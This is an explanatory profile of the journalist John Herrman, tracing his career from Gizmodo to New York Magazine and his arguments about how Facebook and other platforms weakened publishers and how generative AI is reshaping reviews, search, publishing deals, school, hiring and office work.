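# John Herrman: his career in technology journalism and his writing on AI

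## What jobs has John Herrman held, and what did he do in them?

John Herrman is an American journalist who writes about the technology industry and how its products affect their users. He has been New York Magazine's technology columnist since August 2022. In his column, he has covered AI's spread across the web and into schools and offices, and has looked skeptically at how the companies selling AI describe it. He is not a researcher or an engineer, and he came to AI late. By 2022 he had spent fourteen years covering gadgets, social media and the news business.

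### Gizmodo and Popular Mechanics, from 2008

Herrman, who comes from Cary, North Carolina, started at the gadget blog Gizmodo in 2008, while he was at the University of Edinburgh. The date comes from Dzieza's July 2015 profile for The Verge, *Why are the most important people in media reading The Awl?*, which remains the fullest account of his early career. When he joined, Gizmodo belonged to Gawker Media, Nick Denton's group of blogs.

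Herrman's work at Gizmodo was fast-paced and mostly about products. He and his colleague Matt Buchanan, who had joined two years earlier while a student at New York University, wrote up to a dozen posts a day, with headlines such as "What is Gorilla Glass?" Readers found the posts on the site's homepage, through links from other blogs, or through RSS, which lets people subscribe to a site's new posts. Brian Lam, who ran Gizmodo then, told Dzieza that the two were the smartest and most talented people to come through the site. People in the business called them "the gingers," after their hair, and they later worked together at two more publications.

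Herrman also worked as a writer and editor at Popular Mechanics before moving to BuzzFeed. At one time he was a freelance writer in New York and a contributing editor at Gizmodo, according to *John Herrman*, a short biography on SmartPlanet, a CBS site about technology and business.

### BuzzFeed, 2012 to 2014

In early 2012 Buchanan and Herrman left to start FWD, BuzzFeed's technology section. BuzzFeed, known for collecting things people were already sharing online, was trying to become a news publisher. It had hired Ben Smith from Politico as editor-in-chief in December 2011 and announced $15.5 million of venture capital in January. Digiday's *BuzzFeed’s Latest Target*, written in the week FWD opened, gives its slogan as "tech for humans." Buchanan, who headed the section, told Digiday that technology had become culture, like film and music, and that FWD would cover it that way. He wanted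 to reach everyone who used a smartphone or Twitter. FWD planned an advice column and a weekly cartoon, which set it apart from its competitors, the gadget and industry sites Gizmodo, Engadget and The Verge.

Herrman was the deputy editor and took over the section when Buchanan left for The New Yorker, apparently in early 2013. In a comment on the promotion carried by Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, Smith called Herrman one of the "great, original voices on and about the social web" and promised to expand FWD aggressively.

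The move to BuzzFeed changed what Herrman wrote about. Facebook and Twitter were becoming major sources of readers for news sites. Both are platforms, meaning services that host what other people make or sell and decide how it reaches an audience. Herrman began to examine how Facebook in particular was affecting the press. One early article covered "social readers," a partnership between Facebook and news organizations that sent readers to the organizations' sites until Facebook redesigned the feature. Smith later told Dzieza that the piece showed Herrman was among the first reporters to see that media reporting had largely become reporting on technology companies.

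He also wrote long features. Longform, a site that recommended magazine-length journalism, picked two from 2012: one in July about a man's unanswered correspondence with the rapper Jay-Z, and one in October about Alexis Ohanian, co-founder of the discussion site Reddit.

For the second, *Why Is This Man Running For President Of The Internet?*, Herrman joined Ohanian on a bus tour of the Midwest and Mountain states during that year's presidential campaign, in a bus John McCain's campaign had once leased. Reddit had recently helped defeat the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that would have given copyright holders and the government new powers to shut down websites accused of hosting pirated material. Ohanian, then 29, hoped to turn the coalition behind that fight into a lasting political movement. Herrman let him make his case at length, then described the movement's difficulties. It had few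 firm demands beyond net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike) and patent reform. Its base was startup founders, and at one stop a young employee said the senators and the President should be in the room.

The hardest problem was Reddit itself, which had 42 million visitors a month and a staff of just over twenty, and usually left users to police themselves. Earlier that year it had shut a section of sexualized images of underage girls after reports of child pornography. Reddit's managers held that a neutral platform could host broadly similar forums a few clicks away from a question-and-answer session with Barack Obama. Herrman granted that this was logical in a strict philosophical sense but judged it "an impossible sell" to anyone who had never heard of the site. He is friendlier to his subject in this article than in much of his later work,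 but he already tests a company's description of itself.

### The Awl, 2014 to 2016

Herrman worked at BuzzFeed before he joined The Awl. On March 3, 2014, Roush (2014) reported in *Tech journalists Buchanan, Herrman hired by The Awl* that Herrman was leaving BuzzFeed and Buchanan was leaving The New Yorker so that they could work together again. The Awl's *Stick Up For Grabs* (2015), an item about BuzzFeed, confirms this order by ending with a joking disclosure that The Awl's editors had once produced a technology section at BuzzFeed. Some later summaries of Herrman's career, including the one New York Magazine published when it hired him, list the two jobs out of order.

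The Awl was a small New York website about media, culture and politics. Choire Sicha and Alex Balk, both formerly of Gawker, founded it with David Cho in April 2009, after they lost their jobs when the magazine Radar closed. Nieman Lab, Harvard's site about the future of journalism, described it as an alternative to Gawker's pursuit of traffic and search rankings. Its contents were deliberately odd and included reviews of the previous day's weather, personal essays, poetry and tirades against the negroni. Its motto was "Be Less Stupid." According to The Awl's *About* page, the company had no outside investment.

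The Awl was much smaller than BuzzFeed, which Herrman had just left. According to Dzieza, The Awl had a little over a million readers a month in 2015, while BuzzFeed had 190 million. Thirteen people worked for The Awl's whole network, which included the comedy site Splitsider, the women's site The Hairpin, and the personal finance site The Billfold. Sicha said annual revenue was "in the very low seven figures," and the company usually had enough in the bank to cover one to four months' pay. Sicha thought The Awl should never have more than three million readers a month, because a larger audience would include people who couldn't understand it. He once changed the password to the traffic-tracking software without telling the staff, and briefly forgot the new one.

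The Awl had been looking for one editor-in-chief but hired Herrman and Buchanan as co-editors. Buchanan did most of the editing and wrote about architecture, technology and drinks. Herrman kept writing about Facebook, now from outside the companies that depended on it. He told Dzieza that covering such subjects from inside BuzzFeed had meant "torturing yourself" over the significance of the work. Much of his writing concerned the feed, the ranked stream of posts that a platform shows each user. Unlike a homepage, which editors arrange, a feed is arranged by the platform's software, which mixes news stories with family photographs and film trailers. The platform can adjust the feed whenever it likes. Herrman's column on what this did to publishers, The Content Wars, made his reputation in journalism. *Big Day for Media Twitter* (2016), in Brooklyn Magazine, described his media columns as a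 readable mix of "prescience and fevered paranoia."

In March 2015 he also wrote for the online magazine Matter about giving up his iPhone for knock-off devices, and that December The Awl published his very long essay on why famous people no longer needed the press.

Around this time Capital New York, a news site about the city's media and politics, asked Herrman and Buchanan about the state of technology journalism, in an interview that Talking Biz News reprinted. Herrman said it was everywhere, in bits, which he found overwhelming but probably for the best. He disliked the part that was turning into a cross between political and financial reporting. He thought "optics-obsessed envy monsters" were the wrong people to cover enormous companies that seemed not to know how important they were. He preferred writers who treated the big technology stories as science fiction, because they could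 see how "grim and lazy" most of the industry's grand ideas were. The exchange was banter, and Herrman was describing his own school of writing, but his answer is still a fair guide to his method. Buchanan gave Dzieza much the same account, saying that Herrman tended to be early because he read the news as "science fiction of the present."

In the summer of 2015, Herrman said that he loved the job and had no plans to leave, but that anyone in the industry who thought they knew what they would be doing in a couple of years was mistaken. He left within a year. In The Awl's *Job Open (Again)* (2016), he and Buchanan described two years of being "largely obsessed with structures," meaning the systems underneath money, food, cities and apps. Silvia Killingsworth succeeded them. The Awl closed at the end of January 2018, and The New Republic's *Goodbye to Awl That* blamed an advertising market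 that had no use for a small audience whose readers had little in common that a computer could detect.

### The New York Times, from 2016

Herrman went to The New York Times as a David Carr Fellow. The fellowship was named after the paper's media columnist, who died in February 2015 and was famous among younger journalists for the help he gave them. CNN (2015) reported the fellowship's launch that September. It offered a journalist early in his or her career two years in the newsroom. According to Roush (2015), the fellow would cover the intersection of technology, media and culture, and could produce steady news stories, magazine features, investigations or video.

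The New York Times planned to choose one David Carr fellow from more than 600 applicants, but on February 23, 2016 it named three: Herrman, who was 28, Amanda Hess of Slate and Greg Howard of the sports site Deadspin. Dean Baquet, the executive editor, said the paper had found all three too compelling to turn any of them down. They were to start on March 15, with Herrman on the media and business desks (Roush, 2016, *NY Times names three David Carr fellows*). The paper's own story described him as a writer of "long essays about the Internet and technology" (quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading*, 2016).

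Poynter (2016), the journalism institute, published a passage from each winner's application. Herrman's is the closest thing to a statement of purpose from this stage of his career. He argued that technology writers easily fall into telling a story of progress or lamenting sudden change, and that both are only reactions. He credited Carr with the better approach of treating change as "something to be understood and explained before it is resisted or endorsed." He also admired Carr for resisting both the technology industry's evangelism and the media's instinct to protect itself, though the latter is hard to resist for a journalist like Herrman, whose main subject is how technology companies affect journalism.

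He stayed at the Times well past the two years. The Nation's *What ‘The Awl’ Gave Us* described him as still a Carr Fellow when The Awl closed in early 2018, and he was a Times reporter in January 2021, when he went on the New York public radio station WNYC to discuss an article about trying to live without Amazon. WNYC's *John Herrman*, the station's list of his appearances, shows him discussing subjects ranging from fake news on Facebook in November 2016 to the office chat program Slack in June 2019. He also reported for the paper on Twitter's ambitions, Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras and, in a long article of February 2020, the made-up brand names that fill Amazon's listings.

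### New York Magazine, since 2022

Herrman next moved to New York Magazine on August 25, 2022, according to Roush (2022) in *New York Magazine hires Herrman to cover tech*. His formal title was contributing editor, and he was free to write for other publications too. Jebediah Reed, the editor of the magazine's Intelligencer section, welcomed him as "a technology columnist." His beat was technology, the tech industry, digital culture, and how all of these were changing individuals and society.

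Herrman's column appears online at Intelligencer, New York Magazine's section for news, politics, business and technology. Vox Media has owned the magazine since 2019. Herrman was previously a contributing editor, but by January 2025 Intelligencer's *About Us* page listed him among its staff writers as Technology Columnist.

The magazine's description of his beat didn't mention AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about three months after the description appeared. ChatGPT is a chatbot that people write or talk to. It runs on generative AI, software that produces text, images, video or code on request after training on large collections of such material. Much of that material came from the web, including the work of the publishers Herrman had been writing about since his time at BuzzFeed. By February 2024 he was back on WNYC as a guest on a segment about news organizations and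 AI. In the few months before the segment, several publishers had signed deals with AI companies, and The New York Times, his former employer, had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles.

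## What did he argue about platforms and the media before AI?

Herrman argued that news publishers were handing their audiences to platforms, and that most publishers would then have little bargaining power. He developed this argument at The Awl, in The Content Wars and related essays. Three of these essays, all from 2015, contain most of it.

### From websites to apps

Herrman's argument began as a response to a statement Facebook published in January 2015 about the growth of video uploaded directly to its service. Facebook's feed was favoring these videos over clips embedded from YouTube. Nieman Lab, which called Herrman "our depressive Virgil," reprinted much of his response. He wrote that a company that uploaded its videos to Facebook was at best their producer, not their publisher. He thought Facebook saw links to outside pages as "a problem to be solved." If so, the traffic it had been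 sending to thousands of websites might soon disappear.

The next month he extended the point to all of publishing in The Awl's *The Next Internet Is TV*. He started from a remark by someone who worked on an app popular with teenagers, who said that people return to an app often enough to make it real money only if other people are there. He concluded that messaging and social apps would win the loyalty publishers wanted, and they were competing for the same advertising budgets. Publishers were already acting as if they believed this. Vox was posting work directly to social networks, BuzzFeed had a team imagining BuzzFeed without a website at its center, and Vice and CNN had channels inside Snapchat.

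Herrman then supposed that these publishers were right and websites were obsolete. Managers would follow the audience into the apps, where they would reach more people than ever. A few companies would make a lot of money from sponsored work or a share of advertising revenue. Publishers' own websites would come to look like one more app, with hardly any users, and some publishers would close them. Meanwhile, publishers would reshape their work to suit whatever each app rewarded.

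By the end of this process, publishers would resemble the companies that supply programs to television networks. Those companies can make good work and good money, but the network owns the channel and sets the terms. Herrman already had an example in BuzzFeed, which was missing from Snapchat's new section for publishers, reportedly because Snapchat's editors wanted a say in its content. He also mocked a Vox marketing executive who said Facebook video could bring in a fortune "when and if" Facebook let publishers earn anything from it.

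He presented this as a thought experiment and allowed that the web might keep going, but many readers took it as a firm prediction.

### Who owns the audience

Ezra Klein of Vox was more optimistic. He predicted that within three years news organizations would routinely publish to Facebook, Apple News, Snapchat and several other services at once, much as a wire service sends the same story to many newspapers, and would reach people who never visited a news site. Herrman replied later in 2015 in The Awl's *Mutually Assured Content*. He thought the forecast was probably conservative but the comparison too flattering to publishers. Wire services had been more powerful than most of the papers they supplied, while publishers were far weaker than Facebook. Facebook also sold advertising, so it competed with publishers as well as distributing their work.

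Herrman's main point in the essay is that visitors who reached publishers' sites from social networks were "temporarily diverted members of a platform's audience." Many sites had broken traffic records in 2013, largely because of these visitors. Publishers counted them as readers because they landed on the publishers' own pages, where sales teams could sell ads against them. Once the article or video ran inside Facebook, nobody needed to visit the publisher's site. He wrote that 2016 would show "what the price of access will be."

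Publishers also gave up some editorial control, and Herrman offered a small example from his own site, The Awl. Google's advertising software had sent the site a warning about a six-year-old post with a postage-stamp-sized picture of a slightly racy Vanity Fair cover. The editors took the picture down. Google was only selling the site's ads, and Herrman asked what it would do if it were the host.

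In December he turned from readers to sources with *Access Denied*, published in The Awl. It opens with a young employee of a celebrity magazine who was worried about how many Instagram photos the magazine was printing. A celebrity couple expecting a baby might once have sold the news to the highest bidder, or given it to the one magazine that had declined to print a divorce rumor. Now they could post it themselves, and the magazine would still have to run the picture.

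Herrman noted that People magazine had a circulation of 3.5 million and 1.1 million Instagram followers. The celebrity Chrissy Teigen announced her pregnancy to 4.1 million followers, and her partner, the singer John Legend, posted the news to another 2.7 million. Many people presumably followed both of them, but Teigen alone had nearly four times the magazine's Instagram following and more followers than it had print copies. The comparison is rough, since several people may read one copy of a magazine and not every follower sees every post, but it shows why the couple no longer needed People to reach their fans.

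He concluded from this that a magazine's audience and its access to famous people depend on each other. Subscribers and advertisers fund a magazine because it prints things they can't get elsewhere. It gets some of those things because famous people cooperate with it, and they cooperate because it has an audience. A magazine that loses its hold on its audience also loses access, so readers have less reason to come back and the audience shrinks further.

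He found the same panic in other parts of the press. Kobe Bryant had announced his retirement on a website for athletes' own writing. Two large video-game publishers had frozen out the gaming site Kotaku, and critics would not see the new Star Wars film early. Donald Trump was answering reporters' questions on Twitter, usually with an insult. Herrman granted that these cases had different immediate causes (the game publishers were apparently angry about leaks and criticism), but he argued that the subjects of coverage now had less to lose by punishing a publication.

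He was not nostalgic about what was disappearing. He wrote that a reporter who depends on access is "by definition a reporter compromised," but he doubted that a more hostile press would be more rigorous. He expected articles that celebrated or condemned something to do best in the feed, along with explainers that assured people their feelings were justified.

### How the industry received the essays

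Within two weeks of the television essay's publication, the journalist Peter Kafka used it to press Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, at Code/Media, an industry conference in California, Dzieza reported. Cox said that news loaded too slowly on phones and that Facebook was in early talks with publishers about hosting their work. In *Facebook Wants To Help Publishers Fix The Mobile Reading Experience*, Beck quoted his assurance that the company didn't want to "devour and suck in the Internet."

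Cox also insisted that user data, not executives, determined changes to the feed. Griffith (2015), in *Facebook looks to host news content, without ‘devouring the Internet’*, reports that someone in the audience grumbled, "Tell that to the social news apps." These apps were the social readers whose decline Herrman had covered at BuzzFeed. Griffith wrote five weeks after the conference, after news broke that Facebook would soon test hosting articles from The New York Times, BuzzFeed and National Geographic.

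Nick Denton of Gawker followed Cox on stage and endorsed the essay's central idea. He said every publisher had to decide whether to be a content provider on somebody else's platform, subject to somebody else's rules. Fortune (2015) reported that he was still urging media companies that summer to refuse Instant Articles, Facebook's program for hosting their work. The head of a trade group for digital publishers watched both men and admitted, "I believed everything they both said" (Kint, 2015, in *The Next Chapter from Code/Media*). BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Dzieza that he enjoyed Herrman's columns but tended to be more optimistic.

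*Access Denied* met more resistance. Longreads, which admired the series, replied that access depends on prestige as well as reach. It argued that a profile in the Times would confer status even if the paper shrank to a fraction of its size, and that platforms would themselves trade for access by offering stars money, promotion and verified accounts. This is a good objection, and it explains why people with millions of followers still sit for interviews. One of its examples was weaker. Longreads bet that major newspapers had received early word of Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropic pledge, which he announced on Facebook, but added that a Times columnist didn't believe anyone at his paper had.

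The music blog Rocknerd complained more bluntly, in *Access denied*, that everything in the essay was obvious with a moment's thought and that Herrman had no solution. He did not have one. Asked what the media was becoming if not a wire service, he had written, "I have no idea." Herrman himself had called the question behind the television essay "incredibly obvious," but complained that nobody had spent much time on it. His contribution was to follow the consequences several steps further than the people making the decisions.

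### How the forecasts held up

In 2016 Facebook began favoring posts from friends and family over articles from media sites. By that summer, some publishers' posts reached as much as 52% fewer people than in January, according to figures cited by Fortune (2016). Herrman was by then covering these changes for the Times. Mashable had laid off 30 people soon after raising $15 million, and traffic had stopped growing at many large sites. In an article excerpted in Outside the Beltway's *The Steady Decline of News*, he wrote of the move from websites to apps and social platforms, "it is here." A year later, publishers were shifting to video because Facebook wanted it, as the Columbia Journalism Review noted.

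Herrman wrongly expected Facebook to host the news permanently. Facebook instead cut its investment in publishers and shut down Instant Articles, according to Digiday's *Publishers reckon with declining Facebook referral traffic as the platform pulls away*. Majid (2024), in *Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months*, reported that visits from Facebook to 792 news sites fell from 1.3 billion in March 2018 to 561 million in April 2024. Facebook began showing more news again in January 2025, but late that year its referrals were still 43% below their May 2023 level, according to Press Gazette.

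Herrman had mentioned this possibility in *Mutually Assured Content*, where he wondered whether platforms might decide that news "isn't worth the trouble" and concentrate on entertainment. That aside has held up better than the scenario that made him famous. In the television comparison, the network keeps buying programs. Publishers instead adapted to platforms that lost interest in them, which is arguably worse.

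Websites did not wither away either. Average weekly page views across the publishers that the analytics company Chartbeat measures fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) described as a normal change. Readers who came directly to news sites helped make up for losses from search. In 2016, The Awl's network moved everything it had published to Medium, a platform that promised to free it from selling ads, but the arrangement failed and the network moved back out. The New Republic found it ironic that The Awl succumbed to the forces Herrman had described there, though his essays were more about social feeds than the automated advertising that the magazine blamed.

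Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since demanded still more from publishers. New commercial terms, due to take effect in October 2026, appeared to let it crawl the website of any business with an account on its services and use what it found to develop products, including AI. A publisher could refuse only by giving up Meta's business tools and the audience that came with them, according to News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026).

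Herrman had written that most publishers would have "no practical leverage at all," but this time they organized, and collectively they had some. Meta postponed the terms after their joint campaign (Guaglione, 2026, *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*), then paused them in November. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) points out that Meta's existing advertising terms still allow it to crawl advertisers' sites. News publishers are also exempt, at least for now, from Meta's new monthly limits on how many links a Facebook page can post (Tobitt, 2026, *Facebook cash-for-links scheme excludes publishers (for now)*).

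His political forecast was less accurate. In a parenthesis in *Access Denied*, he suggested that Trump's success had made reporters a little crazy and too ready to see the start of a new fascism. He thought it more likely that Trump had released the energy of a long-standing "hideous (and fascistic!) but inherently limited" pocket of opinion. He joked that if he was wrong, readers should send the passage to his future jail cell.

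Eleven months later Trump won the presidency, and he won it again in 2024. People still dispute whether his politics amount to fascism, but Herrman was wrong to write "inherently limited." The phrase also conflicted with the rest of his essay. He had just explained that Trump could ignore hostile publications because his habit of saying whatever got the strongest reaction suited Twitter and Facebook perfectly, which was a reason to expect Trump's following to grow.

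### Turning the argument into reporting

At the Times, Herrman reported on people who had built businesses inside the platforms. His 2016 magazine article covered political pages that existed almost entirely for Facebook's feed, such as Occupy Democrats and The Angry Patriot. He interviewed the people who ran them, including Adam Nicoloff, a 35-year-old online marketer in St. Louis. Nicoloff's page, Make America Great, took in over $30,000 that July and had costs of about $8,000.

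Tech.co's *A Huge Pro-Trump Facebook Page Outsources Content to the Philippines* recounted how a husband and wife in the Philippines searched the internet from nine in the morning until midnight, Eastern time, for political stories that were already spreading, and copied them to Nicoloff's site under urgent headlines. The Facebook page then posted the links, and its followers clicked through to pages packed with ads. Nearly every operator Herrman spoke to was astonished by how angry the commenters were.

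Herrman wrote that such pages were perhaps "the purest expression of Facebook's design," a passage that KQED's *Examining The Ways That Facebook Helped Elect Donald Trump* (2016) quoted two days after the election. His article only partly supported his theory, because these publishers had accepted the feed's terms completely, yet Nicoloff still needed a website to make money. Other reporting supported Herrman's account of the pages' scale. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Craig Silverman of BuzzFeed found that posts from sites like Freedom Daily, where almost half the content was false or misleading, drew on average nearly 19 times as many likes and shares as posts from a mainstream outlet such as CNN. These counts don't show whether the posts changed anyone's vote.

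In his 2020 article on Amazon, Herrman applied the same approach to gloves and water jugs. Shoppers were seeing thousands of products from brands with names like SHSTFD and FRETREE. He interviewed trademark lawyers and looked up trademark records, which linked FRETREE to a business park in Shenzhen (The Hustle's *Trademark gibberish is apparently the secret sauce of third-party Amazon sales*).

The Fashion Law's account of the article traced the names to Amazon's rules. Sellers who joined Amazon's Brand Registry got more control over their listings, more advertising options and help in collecting early reviews. To join, they needed a registered American trademark. The trademark office rejects names that are too similar to existing ones, but random strings of letters rarely are, so sellers, many of them in China, registered those. The name hardly mattered to customers, who were buying a cheap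 product in an Amazon box. A news article in a Facebook feed loses its publisher's identity in much the same way.

Later research supports his argument. In NYU Law's *Jeanne Fromer discusses how Amazon is changing the US trademark system*, the law professor Jeanne Fromer estimates that trademark applications from small businesses have risen from about 100,000 to 200,000 since the registry opened. The brands also don't last. The Fashion Law later reported that almost 700 of them appeared on Amazon's list of its 100 best-selling headphones over two years.

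Herrman wrote in the Times in 2019 that TikTok could fill a feed before the user had added a single friend, by showing people videos and recording what they did. Facebook, by contrast, had built its feed from the people and pages a user chose to follow. According to WARC's summary of the article, he argued that TikTok openly embraced the central control that other platforms pretended not to have, and that they were heading the same way. Schwartz (2026), writing in The Nation, agreed that TikTok had changed the nature of social media. The change also weakens a premise of *Access Denied*. Teigen could bypass People magazine because she had 4.1 million followers, but followers matter less when software decides what everyone sees.

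In a 2024 WNYC interview, *TikTok's Algorithm*, Herrman described how the algorithm works on a new user. It shows some strange videos along with some that resemble what the person has already watched, and tracks which ones hold their attention. Someone who doesn't own a car but lingers on a few car videos will get more of them, and may conclude that TikTok has discovered a hidden interest, when in Herrman's view it has only run a test. He found it more mysterious that so many people were willing to be test subjects in exchange for entertainment. He said TikTok had encouraged the legend of its all-powerful algorithm, which its critics in Washington then used against the company because it was Chinese.

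## How does he think AI is changing the web, school and work?

Herrman thinks generative AI mostly worsens problems that websites, schools and offices already had. Since 2024 he has written about software that takes over small acts of communication, such as writing a product review, a job application or a class essay. These were valuable partly because a person had made the effort. He has used several of the tools and sometimes finds the results good enough, but he writes more about what happens to a website or a workplace when everyone there has them.

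### Reviews, search results and social media

In January 2024 Google announced "Help me write," a Chrome feature that would offer to write for users in text boxes across the web, including those for restaurant reviews and social media posts. Herrman called such features "a massive test of how people actually want to use generative AI," a line the public radio program Texas Standard quoted when interviewing him.

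Until then, he said, people had mostly used AI to write private messages that made them anxious, such as a job application or a tense email to a landlord. Chrome would bring AI into public writing. Someone reading Amazon reviews looks for signs that a real person bought the product and is describing it in their own voice. If many reviewers accept help from the same software, they begin to sound alike, and those signs become harder to find. Herrman worried that honest people would cause this just by accepting convenient help.

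He had been using a similar feature in Gmail for months and had mostly learned to ignore it. He said Google Docs could produce a decent party invitation full of jokes, but a person reading it back might think, "wait, this isn't me." He thought everyone would inevitably try such tools, but not everyone would necessarily keep using them. He wouldn't use one to answer a heartfelt email, but he might use one to make an apartment application more polite.

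In February 2024 Herrman was a guest on *If You Can't Beat 'Em… Join 'Em?*, an episode of WNYC's On the Media. It opened with The Hairpin, a defunct women's site that had belonged to The Awl's network. Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian entrepreneur and DJ, had bought the site and filled it with AI-written posts, many of them about interpreting dreams. Kate Knibbs of Wired, who had profiled him, said that AI cut the time to produce a dozen posts from four hours to 40 seconds. Vujinović told her he owned more than 2,000 sites, and she confirmed a few dozen of them.

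Vujinović's business was a crude form of search optimization, the practice of getting a page to the top of Google's results. Google tends to favor pages that respected sites link to, and those links remain after a site shuts down, so he looked for dead sites that well-known publications had once written about.

In August 2025 Herrman wrote about generative-engine optimization (GEO), which he saw as the successor to search-engine optimization. Marketers using GEO try to influence what chatbots say about a product or subject. On a search engine, they compete to be near the top of a list of links so that people will click on theirs. Because a chatbot writes an answer, a marketer who gets a product into it may not need anyone to visit a page.

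That is bad news for publishers who depend on the visits. Search traffic has been falling, most sharply for small publishers, which is consistent with a move from lists of links to written answers. The decline doesn't show whether marketers have learned to influence those answers.

Herrman wrote about social media in January 2025, after a Meta executive described plans for AI characters with their own biographies, profile pictures and posts. He saw the characters as a further step in automating social life. Software already chose which people's posts a Facebook user saw, and under Meta's plans it would also generate some of the accounts that posted.

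The early reaction was hostile. Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, reported on January 4 that Meta was deleting AI accounts after journalists talked to them and shared the replies. One bot had said that its virtual love resembled the tactics of cult leaders. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* explained that these were older characters, not the new ones. Meta had introduced them more than a year earlier, and they had posted nothing since April 2024, after almost everyone ignored them. Meta's first attempt at AI companions had therefore failed for lack of interest well before the scandal. That counts against the idea that people will readily accept such characters, but it is weak evidence about better ones.

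### Publishers and the AI companies

AI companies had trained their models on news articles, usually without asking. By the time of Herrman's On the Media interview, some of these companies were offering publishers money. He told the host, Brooke Gladstone, that people were confusing two kinds of agreement and that the confusion generally helped OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

In one kind of deal, a news organization got AI tools to experiment with, such as tools for searching large data sets. Microsoft had just announced five such partnerships, including one with the news site Semafor. Herrman found these interesting but minor. The other kind was a license. OpenAI had agreed to pay Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, tens of millions of euros over a few years to use its journalism in products such as ChatGPT. Herrman read the deal partly as a message to other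 publishers that they should talk to OpenAI before suing it.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, after negotiations over a license failed. Herrman, who disclosed that he had worked at the Times for seven years, said that many in the industry saw this as the most credible lawsuit of its kind. The Times argued that copying years of its articles to train a model was not fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. It also showed that ChatGPT could reproduce whole passages from published articles. Herrman thought this challenged OpenAI's main defense, that its models contain only statistical relationships and not the texts themselves. OpenAI called the reproduction of passages a glitch that it was fixing.

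He was less sure about claims that the case would decide the future of journalism. The Times is large, profitable and funded by subscribers, so what works for it may not work for anyone else. He had seen publishers make the mistake of copying larger ones in the 2010s, when Facebook wanted to compete with YouTube and paid a few leading companies, including the Times and BuzzFeed, to produce live video. Those companies hired people to make it. Smaller companies without contracts did the same, and were stranded when Facebook lost interest about a year later. Small publishers have also lost the most search traffic recently, which supports his warning against treating the Times as typical.

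Herrman described the Axel Springer deal as a bet on how people would get their news. If chatbots didn't catch on as a news source, Axel Springer would have sold OpenAI something of little use and would look clever. But if AI spread through everything people do online and the rest of the web filled with spam, a steady supply of reliable reporting would be extremely valuable to an AI company, and Axel Springer would have sold too cheaply. Vox Media, which owns Herrman's employer, New York Magazine, signed its own agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, three months after the interview.

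Herrman thought AI companies would be harder partners for publishers than Facebook had been. In the early years of social media, publishers could believe that the two industries wanted the same thing, because people were reading news on Facebook. AI companies, by contrast, were selling software that automated part of a reporter's job, though he thought it was nowhere near producing valuable stories. He described this as "two industries smashing into each other right at the beginning of their relationship."

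Herrman had no strategy to recommend to publishers, and he didn't think they had missed an obvious one with Facebook. Different publishers had tried different things, he said, and "no one won."

### School and the hiring loop

James D. Walsh, not Herrman, wrote New York Magazine's 2025 article about college students who cheat with ChatGPT. Wendy, a student Walsh interviewed, had used AI to write a paper arguing that learning is what makes people human. When he asked her about the irony, she was unsure what to say. The Verge highlighted the exchange.

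In a column that June, *At Work, at School, and Online, It's Now AI Versus AI*, Herrman (2025) described what happens when people on both sides of a relationship automate their part in it. He argued that students who flock to ChatGPT see school as a series of arbitrary tasks to get through, not as education. He made similar arguments about job hunting, dating apps and Facebook, and called them all "stories about broken systems."

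Hiring is his clearest example. Applicants ask chatbots for résumés that repeat the keywords in a job advertisement. This takes minutes, so they can all apply for many more jobs. Employers receive too many similar résumés to read, so they buy software to screen them. Applicants then have another reason to use a chatbot, because they have to get past the software, and they send more applications because each one is less likely to succeed. Everyone is acting sensibly, but employers learn less and less from résumés.

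LinkedIn applications rose 45% in a year, according to New York Times reporting summarized in EMARKETER's *The AI hiring arms race is pitting bots against recruiters*. Some applicants were using services that scan job listings and apply to hundreds of them automatically. *Robots screening robots* (2026), a Fortune article published a year after Herrman's column, reported that more than half of candidates were using AI to apply for jobs and nearly 90% of companies were using it to screen them. Jeremy Schifeling, a career coach who teaches job seekers at more than 350 universities, told Fortune this was an arms race "that no one wins." He advises job seekers to put the chatbot away and write to the recruiter as one person to another.

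Herrman blamed the platforms as much as AI. Platforms like LinkedIn promise to connect workers with employers, he wrote, but have instead "installed themselves between them," so that both sides must pay or cheat. He had earlier made the same argument about Facebook and publishers. LinkedIn offers AI tools to both sides, with a résumé builder for applicants and a hiring assistant for recruiters.

He also claimed that such arms races only take hold when a system people don't respect has already set them against one another. That is harder to accept, because a hundred people who want the same job are competing however much they respect the employer. If 99 of them can apply in five minutes, the last has a good reason to do the same, so easy automation and scarce jobs are enough to start an arms race. Wendy doesn't fit the theory neatly either. She told Walsh that AI might be taking away her ability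 to think critically, which suggests that she valued the skill, but she could no longer imagine living without the software. Herrman's theory probably explains why so few people feel guilty about automating a cover letter better than it explains why they started.

When he discussed Chrome in 2024, Herrman stressed that people could decline to use AI. The loop also qualifies that point, because an applicant can still decline, but the disadvantage of doing so depends on what all the other applicants do.

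### Brain fry and the simulated manager

Many office workers now direct AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A programmer might have one agent adding features to an app while another compiles a report. In April 2026, Herrman discussed the effects on workers in *You might be suffering from AI brain fry*, an episode of NPR's *It's Been a Minute*.

The term "brain fry" comes from researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines it as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. The researchers surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. According to Search Engine Journal, the survey took place in January 2026, and 58% of respondents were individual contributors and 41% were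 leaders.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reported that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced brain fry. Among marketers, the figure was 25%. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. The Work Forward's newsletter article *AI Brain Fry* links the condition to 39% more major errors and an increase from 25% to 34% in the share of people intending to quit. Workers reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity with four or more, according to Fortune (2026).

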